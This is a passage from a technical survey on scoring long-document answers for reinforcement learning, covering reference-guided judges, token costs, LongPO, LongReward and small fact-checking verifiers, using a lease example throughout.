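Candidate C raises the same difficulty as the factory strike in the annual report, because the judge can't check whether its extra claim is true. A better judge wouldn't help. A second lease could lack the exception but be otherwise identical, and the query, the reference and candidate C could all stay the same. The judge would then receive the same text for both leases and have no basis for scoring C differently. But C should beat A under the first lease and lose to it under the second, so whichever candidate the judge scores higher, it is wrong about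 one of the leases.

The judge can only guess, based on how often such additions are true. If 70% of the policy's extra claims are true, and a true one always makes an answer better, a judge that always prefers the fuller answer will be right 70% of the time. Judging by plausibility might do slightly better. But an exception for the sale of the building is plausible in a lease, and a language model might invent one for the same reason.

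C's result depends on the form of the score. A yes/no grader that requires strict equivalence would fail C, the best answer, along with B. A more lenient grader would pass both A and C, leaving them tied. If the score is a win probability, A should get about 50%, since it matches the reference. C could score well above or below that, depending on whether the judge accepts the exception. A scalar reward model biased towards longer responses might correctly rank C first, but because of its length rather than its accuracy.

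StepFun's penalty for fabricated citations would be difficult to apply here. If C cites "Schedule 4, paragraph 9" for the exception, a judge without the lease can't check whether that paragraph exists. *LongReward* could look for the paragraph because its faithfulness check searches the document for support, but it would still have to retrieve the right passage.

C may not reach the judge, because a verifier that requires the reference to support every claim would remove it along with B. A verifier that excludes only contradictions would let C through.

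### Counting the tokens

Suppose the lease is 100,000 tokens long, the query is 50 tokens and the reference is 400. The policy has written sixteen candidates of 500 tokens each. Ignoring the scoring instructions, a judge that reads the lease again for every candidate processes

$$16 \times (100{,}000 + 50 + 500) = 1{,}608{,}800 \text{ tokens}.$$

With the three-part input, it processes

$$16 \times (50 + 400 + 500) = 15{,}200 \text{ tokens},$$

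which is about 106 times fewer. A verifier that reads the same three texts would add up to 15,200 more, still a small number.

The larger addition comes from producing the reference. If a person or a dataset has already supplied one, scoring requires only the 15,200 tokens that the judge reads. If a model has to write it, that model must read the lease and the query once, which adds 100,050 tokens and brings the total to 115,250. The judge that rereads the lease then uses 14 times as many tokens, down from 106 times as many when the reference is already supplied.

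The advantage also depends on the number of candidates. The table gives the tokens read without a verifier. For the cached lease, it counts only tokens the judge processes for the first time.

| Method | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lease read again for each candidate | 100,550 | 201,100 | 1,608,800 | 6,435,200 |
| Three-part input, existing reference | 950 | 1,900 | 15,200 | 60,800 |
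| Three-part input, model writes the reference | 101,000 | 101,950 | 115,250 | 160,850 |
| Lease cached, new tokens only | 100,550 | 101,050 | 108,050 | 132,050 |

Having a model write a reference saves compute only when there are two or more candidates to score, because the same reference can be used for all of them.

Caching narrows the gap, because a server can store the intermediate values a language model computes for each token (the KV cache) and reuse them for any input that begins with the same text. If the prompt puts the lease and the query first and the candidate last, the judge processes the lease only once. By this count, it processes slightly fewer new tokens than the three-part method with a model-written reference.

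Even with caching, the server has to keep the stored values in memory, and every new token still attends to all 100,000 tokens of the lease. This extra computation matters most for a generative judge that writes long explanations.

Providers may also charge less for cached input. If they charged a tenth of the normal price, sixteen judgments with the cached lease would cost as much as about 258,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 115,250 for the three-part method including the reference. The cost ratio would fall from 14 to a little over two.

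A cache helps only if it is still available when the next request arrives. StepFun faced this problem when training search agents, whose inputs grow over many steps. It sent every request from a session to the same machine, which could then reuse the stored values. This and a second change, which let generation and training run independently, together made training about ten times as efficient. It is unclear how much of that gain came from caching.

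A training run can require a very large number of judgments. For human-preference tasks, StepFun samples eight responses to each of 512 prompts per round, or 4,096 responses in total. These are not long-document tasks, but if each prompt came with a document as long as the lease, an uncached judge would read about 412 million tokens per round. With the three-part input, the judge would read 3.9 million, and having a model write all the references would add about 51 million. The developer could reuse those references in later rounds with the same prompts, though the candidates would be new.

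Comparing each of the sixteen candidates with a fixed reference takes 16 judgments, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair of candidates. With the lease in each input and no caching, those 120 comparisons would require about 12.1 million tokens. A fixed reference would therefore reduce computation even for a judge that could read the whole lease.

A model-written reference takes the least compute when the policy itself writes it. The policy already has to read the lease to produce the candidates, so with a cache it can write one more response using little more compute than it takes to generate 400 tokens. But a reference from the same model is likely to share the candidates' mistakes. If the policy tends to misread the lease and answer month 12, the reference may contain the same error, and the verifier would then exclude the correct candidates.

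## Where the reference comes from and how the judge should use it

To keep the reference from sharing the policy's mistakes, a developer can get it from a person, an existing dataset, a stronger model that reads the document, or a model that reads only the passage with the answer. Any of these references can still be wrong or incomplete.

### Four sources and their errors

A person who has read the document carefully can write the best reference, but few people will read a 300-page report to answer one question about it. *LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that human annotation becomes impractical and less reliable as the text gets longer. Human annotators are most likely to leave something out, because a reader who has found a clause that answers the question has little reason to read on to the schedules.

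A dataset's gold answer is already available, but its author may have written it for another purpose. A gold answer of a few words is enough to check a date but helps little in comparing two explanations. Longer gold answers can contain more than a good response needs. *LFQA-E*, a benchmark by Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) for judges of paragraph-length answers, takes its English references from the top-ranked replies on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Two annotators checked each reply, and either could reject it. The reply on how people came to measure time passed this check, although it also compares the Gregorian and Persian calendars. The judge shouldn't mark a candidate down for leaving out that comparison.

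A stronger model can write a reference for any query. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) paid about $40 for 60,000 references from the language model DeepSeek-V3, but the prompts were short. A model that has to read a long document can make the same errors as a long-context judge, such as overlooking a passage in the middle. These errors are hard to notice because a wrong reference is as fluent as a correct one.

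Giving the model only the relevant passage avoids most of the problems of long inputs, but the reference then depends on the choice of passage. If the passage is the lease's termination clause and the exception is in a schedule, the reference will omit the exception even if the model reads the clause perfectly.

### LongPO and answers from short passages

*LongPO* uses answers from short passages to train a model on long documents. In principle, the method needs an extractor that finds everything in a document relevant to a given question. Chen and colleagues consider such an extractor impractical, so they choose the passage first and have the model write a question about it:

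1. Sample a passage of up to 32,000 tokens from a long document, which in the first round has 64,000 to 128,000 tokens.
2. Have the model write several questions or instructions based on the passage, and pick one at random.
3. Have the same model respond twice, once from the passage and once from the whole document.
4. Label the response from the passage as preferred and the other as rejected.

No judge compares the two responses. *LongPO* assumes that the model does better with the passage than with the whole document. This is plausible in the first round for Mistral-7B, which has a window of 32,000 tokens, but less certain in later rounds, when the model has already learned to read longer documents. The response from the whole document could also be better because it includes something relevant from outside the passage, but *LongPO* would still label it as rejected.

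The training loss resembles DPO. Let $D_s$ be the short passage, $y_c$ the response from the passage and $y_r$ the response from the whole document $D$. For one question $q$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid q,D)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid q,D_s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid q,D)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid q,D_s)}\right).$$

This loss differs from plain DPO in the denominators, where the frozen copy $\pi_0$ reads only the passage. In plain DPO, $\pi_0$ would read the whole document, which it does badly, and the loss would keep the policy close to that bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.01 and add a term with weight 1 that trains the model to predict the long text and the preferred responses.

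Mistral-7B's average on three tasks from ∞Bench, a test with inputs of over 100,000 tokens, rose from 13.8 to 39.3 after training at 128,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on the passage-based responses alone raised it to 30.0, and plain DPO on the same pairs raised it to 25.6. So the responses were good enough to learn from, but the preference labels were not much use without the change to the frozen copy.

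Some of Mistral's improvement must come from extending its context window, since the original model couldn't read the test documents in full. But Qwen2.5-7B already accepted 128,000 tokens, and its average still rose from 27.1 to 40.5. Its score on LongBench-Chat, which tests whether a model follows instructions about long texts, fell from 5.80 to 5.75.

A response written from a passage could also serve as the reference in *S2L-RM*. But in *LongPO* the question comes from a known passage, while the passage that answers a user's question has to be found. Handling users' questions would mean either building the extractor that Chen and colleagues avoided or accepting that the reference will sometimes miss relevant material.

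### How much a reference helps on short tasks

Several earlier studies gave references to model judges, including *No Free Labels* (2025) by Krumdick and colleagues, on the limits of such judges without human grounding. Shi and colleagues thought the earlier tests covered too narrow a range of tasks and judges. They tested 11 open-weight judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 1,385 comparisons from five datasets with human preference labels. The references came from GPT-4o. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average of the two, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 50%.

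These are ordinary short tasks, such as rewriting a text or answering a question, and the judge sees the whole task. The results therefore measure how much a reference helps the judge, but not whether it can replace a document the judge hasn't seen.

| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Older prompt (plain baseline) | None | 72.3% |
| Older prompt | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt | None | 73.7% |
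| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

The older prompt presents the reference as the output of a strong AI assistant but doesn't explain how to use it. RefEval describes the reference as effective and factually correct and tells the judge to check each response's facts against it. The judge must also work out why the reference is a good response and how closely each candidate matches it. Other rules favour brief responses and discourage content that goes beyond the reference.

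In RefMatch, the judge's "goal is to determine which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference". Words shared with the reference don't count if the response fails to follow the instruction, and the judge should again discourage extra content.

Adding a reference improved the older prompt by 1.7 points, but RefEval was 5.4 points ahead of Shi and colleagues' own reference-free prompt. RefEval and that reference-free prompt are worded almost identically apart from the reference and the rules for using it, so the reference and rules together should account for most of the 5.4 points.

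Some of RefEval's advantage over older reference prompts may have other causes. The prompt from HREF, one of the five datasets, also tells the judge to compare responses with the reference, including on factual accuracy. It scored 74.8%, and more than half of the gap to RefEval comes from LLMBar-Adversarial, where it scored 62.3% and RefEval 74.9%. In that dataset, the worse response departs from the instruction but is deliberately made attractive, with an engaging tone or good formatting. The HREF prompt also asks which response the judge prefers aesthetically, which is unhelpful on such pairs.

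### Which judges benefit

Weaker judges gained the most from RefEval. Compared with the reference-free prompt, it raised Mistral-7B from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 71.8% to 79.4%. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 0.3 points. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%, contrary to the claim in an appendix to the paper that every judge improved.

GPT-4o gained little from references it had written itself, scoring 87.6% with RefEval and 86.8% without a reference. With RefMatch it dropped to 84.6%, so an instruction that helps weak judges can make a strong one worse. The small gain from RefEval is unsurprising, because a reference GPT-4o wrote itself gives it almost no new information. In a long-context task, the reference contains facts from a document the judge hasn't read, so it should be more useful to a strong judge than these results suggest.

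References also made the 11 judges more consistent with one another. Average agreement between two judges was 81.4% with RefEval and 76.6% without a reference, which Shi and colleagues attribute to shared grounding. But more accurate judges agree more often anyway. If two judges make independent errors and each is right with probability $a$, they agree with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2.$$

Raising $a$ from 73.7% to 79.1% increases this by about 5.7 points, slightly more than the 4.8 points observed. The higher agreement is therefore not separate evidence that references help. Judges with the same faulty reference could also agree on the wrong response.

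In all these tests, the judge compares two responses directly. *S2L-RM* scores one candidate at a time, which Shi and colleagues also tested, using a 1-to-5 scale. A reference raised the 11 judges' average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%, which is 5.5 points below RefEval's pairwise result. A five-point scale produces many ties, so a reward model with finer scores might lose less accuracy relative to pairwise comparison.

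### Better, worse and multiple references

To test how much near-perfect references help, Shi and colleagues had an expert on their team revise GPT-4o's references for 23 of the 319 LLMBar-Adversarial items. The expert saw only the instructions, not the candidates or the human labels. With RefEval, GPT-4o's accuracy over the whole dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and three other judges gained 1.8 or 1.9 points.

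GPT-4o had already misjudged all 23 items, so its score could hardly have gone down. A gain of 1.6 points is about five items, so most of those errors remained even with a better reference. In these cases, the way the judge used the reference was probably a bigger problem than the quality of the reference.

Weaker references helped less. On four of the datasets, the judge Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from Tulu-2-7B, a small, old model, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. The smaller judge Qwen2.5-7B rose from 71.0% to 73.1% with Tulu's references, close to the 73.5% it reached with GPT-4o's.

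These results are less reassuring about wrong references than about mediocre ones. On a short task, a judge that knows the subject can notice an error in the reference and ignore it. It can't do that if the reference gives the wrong month for ending a lease. Suppose two candidates disagree about the month and one agrees with the reference. A judge that always trusts the reference will be right as often as the reference is. If 90% of the references are correct, its accuracy on such pairs is 90%, however capable it is.

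Using several references can reduce this error. If three references are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, provided their errors are independent and there are only two possible answers. References from similar models will share errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Shi and colleagues had judges compare each pair several times, with a reference from a different model each time, and took a majority vote. Average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five.

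Two prompts that each included three references scored 76.2% and 74.8% on four datasets, compared with 78.2% for RefEval with a single reference. Neither prompt contains RefEval's detailed rules, so the extra references may not be the cause of the lower scores.

### Training with a reference-guided judge

Shi and colleagues also used references to train two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They first fine-tuned each model on DeepSeek-V3's references for 60,000 instructions. Each model then wrote five responses per instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, with the reference in the prompt. For each instruction, they used the best and worst responses as a pair for DPO.

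The table compares this judge with other ways of choosing the DPO pairs. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare a model's responses with GPT-4's, using another language model as judge. ArmoRM is a reward model with 8 billion parameters that needs human or AI preference labels for training.

| Source of the DPO preferences | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
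| No DPO, fine-tuning only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| The model itself, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model itself, with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Judging with the reference scored 2.3 to 5.6 points higher than judging without it in all four columns. It was about level with ArmoRM on Llama and slightly ahead on Qwen, where the smallest differences are within the margin of error. Word overlap with the same references was much less effective on AlpacaEval, so the judge was doing more than counting shared words.

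Fine-tuning on the references contributed even more in some cases. Llama scored 25.0 on AlpacaEval before any of this training and 53.9 after fine-tuning on the references alone. A developer who has a reference for every long document should therefore consider training the policy on those references as well as giving them to a judge.

The researchers repeated the Llama experiment with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Compared with judging without a reference, judging with these references raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.8 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.6. The gap between these gains is hard to explain, and the result doesn't support a precise estimate of how much reference quality matters.

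### Long-form answers

In Shi and colleagues' tests, references mainly helped judges that were already fairly accurate. Fan and colleagues' *LFQA-E* is a harder test, with 7,323 comparisons of paragraph-length answers to 1,618 questions in English and Chinese. They chose responses of similar quality, such as student answers with close marks, and allowed ties. The Chinese references come from teachers and professors who set exam questions.

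People with doctorates matched the labels 79.9% of the time. The best judge in the main comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, got 60.9%, and GPT-5 got 62.5% in an additional test. All the judges were well below human accuracy even though they had a good reference answer. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer judges may do better.

Ties explain part of the difference. GPT-4o correctly identified only 9.2% of the English pairs that people had called equal. Removing ties raised its average over both languages from 57.5% to 63.9%. Ties matter less for DPO training, since a developer can discard pairs that are too close to call.

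Two scalar reward models from the Skywork series did poorly even without the ties, at 57.6% and 55.4%. Choosing the response with more words in common with the reference, measured by ROUGE, gave 55.7%. An ordinary scalar model may therefore gain little from a reference that it was not trained to use.

Some judges did better on these longer answers when they wrote an explanation before the verdict. Without it, Qwen2.5-32B fell from 63.5% to 57.3% on the English questions and DeepSeek-V3 from 57.9% to 51.9%, though GPT-4o barely changed. On Shi and colleagues' shorter tasks, the older prompt did slightly worse with an explanation (71.2%) than without one (72.3%). Writing an explanation may help more with longer answers because the judge has to compare several separate points with the reference.

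*LFQA-E* has no condition without references, so it doesn't measure how much they help. Its labels also depend on the references, because annotators picked out the key information in the reference, looked for it in both responses, and chose the response with more of it. They could treat other material as irrelevant, even if it was true and useful.

### Bias towards resemblance

A judge can reward a candidate for resembling the reference instead of checking whether the candidate is right. One failure in *LFQA-E* concerns how the police find a fugitive. The reference recommends looking for people the suspect relies on, alerting local television, scanning licence plates and using social media. One response covers friends and family, roadblocks, phones and social media, and adds that police can trace card payments and cash withdrawals.

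GPT-4o chose the other response, writing that it "more closely mirrors" the reference. It also wrote that credit card tracking is ineffective according to the reference, which doesn't mention credit cards. The extra suggestion should at worst have been neutral, but the judge used this made-up claim to count it against the response.

RefEval and RefMatch could cause similar errors because both discourage content beyond the reference. In the lease example, both would tend to penalise candidate C, the best answer, for adding the exception that the reference omits. A judge might avoid this error by deciding that the exception is relevant and therefore not "extraneous", the word that both prompts use. That is less likely with RefMatch, because no candidate could match the reference better than a copy of it.

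The rule against extra content is sensible if the policy usually makes up its additions, but harmful if most of them are true and useful. Shi and colleagues didn't test RefEval with only this rule removed, so we don't know how much it contributes to accuracy. It probably helps on LLMBar-Adversarial, because the worse responses there are attractive but depart from the instruction.

Training would reinforce the bias. If the judge keeps choosing the candidate without the exception, DPO teaches the policy to leave such exceptions out, even when it has read the document correctly. The policy would then learn to make the same omissions as whoever wrote the references.

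RevisEval (2025), a method that Shi and colleagues discuss, adapts the reference to each response. For candidate C, this could mean adding the exception to the reference so that the judge no longer penalises C for including it. But if the model that revises the reference can't see the lease, it may copy an invented exception as readily as a real one. Using different references for different candidates would also make their scores harder to compare.

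A safer instruction would let the judge penalise a candidate for contradicting the reference or leaving out one of its important points, as long as the reference is reliable. The judge should neither reward nor penalise an addition until something with access to the document has checked it.

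## Checking a candidate's facts before scoring it

A judge that hasn't seen the document can give too much weight to good writing, even when the reference contains the facts it needs. In the lease example, suppose candidate A is one blunt line with the right terms, while candidate B is written in tidy paragraphs but gives month 12 instead of month 18. If the judge awards B two points for presentation and takes off one for disagreeing with the reference, B is a point ahead, and under the Bradley–Terry model it beats A 73% of the time.

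Errors like B's are common even in strong models. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a supplied text. The rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A factual verifier tries to remove candidates with such errors before the judge can reward their style.

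### From claims to a verdict

Verification usually takes four steps:

1. Split the candidate into claims that make sense on their own, replacing pronouns with names.
2. Compare each claim with a trusted text and label it as supported, contradicted or not covered.
3. Combine the labels into one number, such as the share of claims with support.
4. Keep the candidate if that number reaches a threshold.

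Many checkers use only two labels in step 2. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) puts contradicted and uncovered claims in the same class, on the grounds that outright contradiction is rare in this kind of task. That does little harm if the trusted text is the whole lease, since a term that appears nowhere in the lease is probably invented. But a 400-token reference leaves out nearly everything in a 100,000-token lease. With only two labels, candidate C's true exception would count against C just as B's wrong month counts against B.

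Labelling each claim as either supported or unsupported can be too strict even when the trusted text is complete. *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small pilot study from 2026, applied RAGAS, a standard faithfulness metric, to 20 responses and reports that all of them lost marks, including five that the author had judged clean. The metric counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

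Splitting a response into sentences helps, but splitting the sentences further seems to add little. Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, combines the readings of three commercial models. On a set of news summaries about three sentences long, it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught 21 when it judged each summary as a whole. GauntletScore was right on 15 summaries that this model got wrong, eight of them because it read one sentence at a time and isolated a single wrong detail.

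In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 break claims into smaller facts before ten checkers judged them. No checker's average changed by more than half a point. Most claims in their test were already single sentences, so this result doesn't conflict with the one for news summaries.

### Precision and completeness

A candidate can be entirely true and still omit most of the answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, score long answers with a metric that separates precision (are the claims true?) from completeness (are there enough of them?). If a response makes $n$ claims, of which $S$ have support, and a good answer should contain $K$ correct claims, then

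$$P=\frac{S}{n},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$F_1$ is zero if no claim has support. It is high only when $P$ and $R$ are both high.

The scores for the lease depend on whether the verifier reads the reference or the lease itself. The reference contains three terms, so $K=3$. The lease also contains the exception for a sale of the building, so $K=4$.

| Candidate | $P$, $R$ against the reference | $F_1$ | $P$, $R$ against the lease | $F_1$ |
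|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| A (three correct terms) | 3/3, 3/3 | 1.00 | 3/3, 3/4 | 0.86 |
| B (wrong month) | 2/3, 2/3 | 0.67 | 2/3, 2/4 | 0.57 |
| C (adds the exception) | 3/4, 3/3 | 0.86 | 4/4, 4/4 | 1.00 |

A and C swap places. The reference makes C's best feature look like a loss of precision and hides that A is incomplete.

A threshold on precision alone would reward responses that say very little. A response that says only "The tenant may leave early on certain terms" makes one true claim and scores 100%. Luo and colleagues found that caution can sharply lower a model's score. When they tested a method that teaches models to abstain if they are likely to be wrong, Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 65.6 to 30.2.

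The formula for $R$ counts claims without checking whether they are relevant. A candidate that lists the deposit, the parking rules and the date rent is due would score 3/4 for completeness against the lease without answering the question. A reference is a better guide to relevance, because its author has already selected what matters.

The share of supported claims is also a poor way to detect a serious error in a long response. If B made ten claims and only the month was wrong, its precision would be 90%. A version of C with six supported claims and two true claims that the reference doesn't cover would score 75%. Any threshold between the two would keep B's wrong answer and remove C's correct one. It would be safer to exclude a candidate for contradicting the reference on an important point and to treat uncovered claims separately.

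### How accurate small checkers are

Most of the recent accuracy figures come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024) that now combines 11 datasets of claims, source texts and human labels. The best checker in that paper matched GPT-4 with 770 million parameters, so even then the task didn't require a large model.

The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's success rates at accepting supported claims and rejecting unsupported ones. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%. The results in the table come from Rao and colleagues for ThinknCheck and MiniCheck-7B, *HalluGuard* (2025) for Qwen3-32B, and Hobbs and Hinson for the rest.

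| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (general model) | 32 billion | 77.6% |
| GauntletScore | three commercial models | 79.5% |

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test and released its prediction for every claim. Their 95% interval is 78.5% to 80.5%, so most of the differences in this table are too small to matter.

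Faulty labels make it hard to tell how good these checkers are. Si and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and another benchmark, HoVer, are ambiguous and 6.6% have the wrong label. On cleaned versions of both, their 8-billion-parameter FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4, and GPT-5.2 had 86.1. Macro-F1 averages a precision-and-recall score over the two classes, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table. Checking 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

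Small checkers are much less reliable outside familiar material. Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck on the development portion of LLM-AggreFact, which probably helped it on the test portion. On scientific claims, it scored 64.7% and MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%. On claims that require school-level arithmetic, ThinknCheck scored 52.2% and MiniCheck-7B scored 51.3%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. Such a checker would be a poor choice for checking claims about an annual report if the candidate has subtracted one year's costs from another's.

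How well a fact checker works also depends on the type of task. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a self-hosted research assistant, tested a MiniCheck model with under a billion parameters on 120 responses. On question answering, the model's AUROC was 0.95, meaning it would score a random faithful response above a random unfaithful one 95% of the time. On the other two types of task, its AUROC was only 0.71 and 0.72.

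Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a checker makes more often. Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore kept 81.9% of supported claims and flagged 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its component models, which Hobbs and Hinson call Reader A, kept 89.1% and flagged 66.6%. A developer might prefer GauntletScore when candidates are plentiful and Reader A when they are few, since Reader A wrongly rejects fewer supported claims.

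Checking against a reference has an advantage here because the text is short. Reader A's balanced accuracy was 80.2% for source texts under 200 words and 74.7% for those of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets varies with length, so length may not explain the whole difference.

### The trust region as a filter

In *S2L-RM*, the verifier keeps only candidates within a trust region around the reference. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, of which 700 are correct, and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. These numbers are invented. The kept set has

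$$700\times0.9+300\times0.2=630+60=690$$

candidates, and 60 of them, or 8.7%, are wrong. That is down from 30%, at the cost of discarding 310 candidates.

The filter also reduces the share of pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect response. With random pairing, that share falls from about 42% in the original set to 16% in the kept set. A judge that can't check the facts is most likely to be misled by style in these mixed pairs.

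But 8.7% is an average over all queries, and the filter does much worse on hard ones. If only two of sixteen candidates are correct, a verifier with the same rates keeps 1.8 correct candidates and 2.8 incorrect ones on average, so about 61% of what it keeps is wrong. The verifier would have to be stricter on hard queries to give the judge the same protection.

The invented rates are also optimistic for long responses. If a candidate makes five true claims and must have support for all of them, the verifier keeps it with probability $k^5$, where $k$ is the chance of keeping one true claim. Reader A's rate of 89.1% would keep only 56% of such candidates, and GauntletScore's 81.9% would keep 37%. To keep 90% of them, the verifier would have to keep 97.9% of true claims. These figures assume independent errors, but real errors probably cluster in the same responses, which would make the losses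 smaller.

Godbole and Jia (2025) observed errors growing in this way when they re-evaluated five checkers in *Verify with Caution*. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points and the share of summaries containing such a claim by up to 29.8 points.

A developer could use a soft score instead of a hard cut-off. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) derives such a score from the probability of a verifier's verdict, and shows that models as small as 7 billion parameters can learn to produce useful ones. Combining this score with the judge's would penalise a doubtful candidate without rejecting it. But a very polished answer might make up for the penalty, which would bring back some of the original problem.

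### Which correct candidates are lost

In the invented example, the verifier discards 70 correct candidates. These are probably not a random sample of the 700, because a verifier tends to reject correct responses that differ from the reference.

Some of the claims a checker rejects will be true but worded differently from the source. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by how many of their word pairs also appear in the source, and found that all five checkers they tested often rejected true claims that shared few word pairs with it. The models in their test are now old, but GauntletScore has a similar weakness. It kept only 65% of the supported claims in a dataset of heavily paraphrased one-sentence summaries.

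The opposite error favours candidates that copy the reference and change one detail. In summarisation and long answers, the checkers that Godbole and Jia tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims that overlapped heavily with the source. Candidate B could easily be such a case, since it might match the reference word for word except for "12" in place of "18".

Comparing numbers directly can reject a true claim if its number isn't in the source, for example when the source says 60 days and the claim says two months. GauntletScore includes a rule that makes this comparison. Where that rule decided the verdict, it rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones.

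Other discarded candidates will contain true additions. Suppose 100 of the 700 correct candidates add something useful that the reference omits, and the verifier keeps 40 of those 100 and 590 of the other 600. It still keeps 90% of correct candidates overall, but 60 of the 70 it discards contain useful additions. Best-of-N selection could then never choose those 60.

A developer can look for these problems, and for errors in the reference, by reading a sample of rejected candidates alongside the document. The verifier's overall accuracy won't reveal them.

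### LongReward and retrieved passages

*LongReward* (2024; ACL 2025) checks facts against the document itself. Its reward is the average of four scores, each from 0 to 10, for helpfulness, logicality, faithfulness and completeness. The experiments used Zhipu AI's GLM-4 as the judge.

The faithfulness check covers roughly one factual statement per sentence and skips introductions, summaries and conclusions drawn from earlier parts of the response. For each statement, a retriever finds the five most relevant passages of 128 tokens, and the judge decides whether they give full, partial or no support. If $a_i$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 accordingly, the score for $n$ statements is

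$$\frac{10}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i.$$

To score completeness, the judge takes extracts from segments of 4,096 tokens, so that it doesn't overlook material in the middle or near the end of the document. It then reads all the extracts together and gives a score.

Averaging makes this reward more lenient than a filter. A response with ten statements, one of them unsupported, loses one point for faithfulness but only a quarter of a point overall. One extra point for helpfulness cancels that loss. The scoring prompt also allows partial support when more than half of a statement is right, so B's wrong month could count as half correct if all three lease terms are in one sentence.

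To test the reward, the researchers rated responses by hand to make 464 preference pairs. The responses came from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answering questions from LongBench-Chat, a set of 50 real queries about long texts. The table gives the share of pairs on which each method agreed with the human preference.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| LongReward | 66.2% |
| LongReward without helpfulness | 63.1% |
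| LongReward without logicality | 62.3% |
| LongReward without faithfulness | 57.8% |
| LongReward without completeness | 57.8% |
| Short-context reward model, no document | 58.3% |
| GLM-4 comparing both responses, with the document | 57.1% |

The short-context reward model read only the query and the response, yet its accuracy was 1.2 points higher than that of GLM-4, which saw both responses and the whole document. This is the most direct evidence so far that a judge can leave out the document without losing accuracy, but the lead amounts to only about six pairs, and each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. It is safer to conclude that the document gave GLM-4 no measurable advantage.

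That conclusion dates from 2024. In Subramanian's much later test, GPT-5.6 judged about 81% of long-document pairs correctly when given the document. The two tests used different pairs and labels, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but current models may not share GLM-4's difficulty.

The same table also shows that a judge does worse without the document. Removing either faithfulness or completeness, which depend on the document, lowered LongReward's result by 8.4 points. Removing helpfulness lowered it by 3.1 points, and removing logicality lowered it by 3.9. The short-context reward model had no reference response either, so its 58.3% doesn't show how well a judge would do with the three-part input.

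### Training with LongReward

The researchers then sampled ten responses to each training question and used the ones with the highest and lowest rewards as a DPO pair. They compared this with two other ways of choosing pairs. One used the short-context reward model, and the other always preferred GLM-4's response to the smaller model's own. GPT-4o rated the answers, and the figures are averages over four kinds of long-context task.

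| Source of the DPO pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No DPO, fine-tuning only | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Short-context reward model | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| GLM-4's response preferred | 56.2 | 60.5 |
| LongReward | 59.9 | 62.1 |

LongReward improved the two models by 4.9 and 5.5 points. The short-context reward model, which had no access to the documents, produced a quarter of that gain for Llama and 60% of it for GLM-4-9B. For GLM-4-9B in particular, a judge that improves only general qualities such as helpfulness can apparently produce much of the gain.

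Human raters also preferred the Llama model trained with LongReward, which won 54% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model and lost 8%. The raters were two of the paper's authors, though they didn't know which model had written each response.

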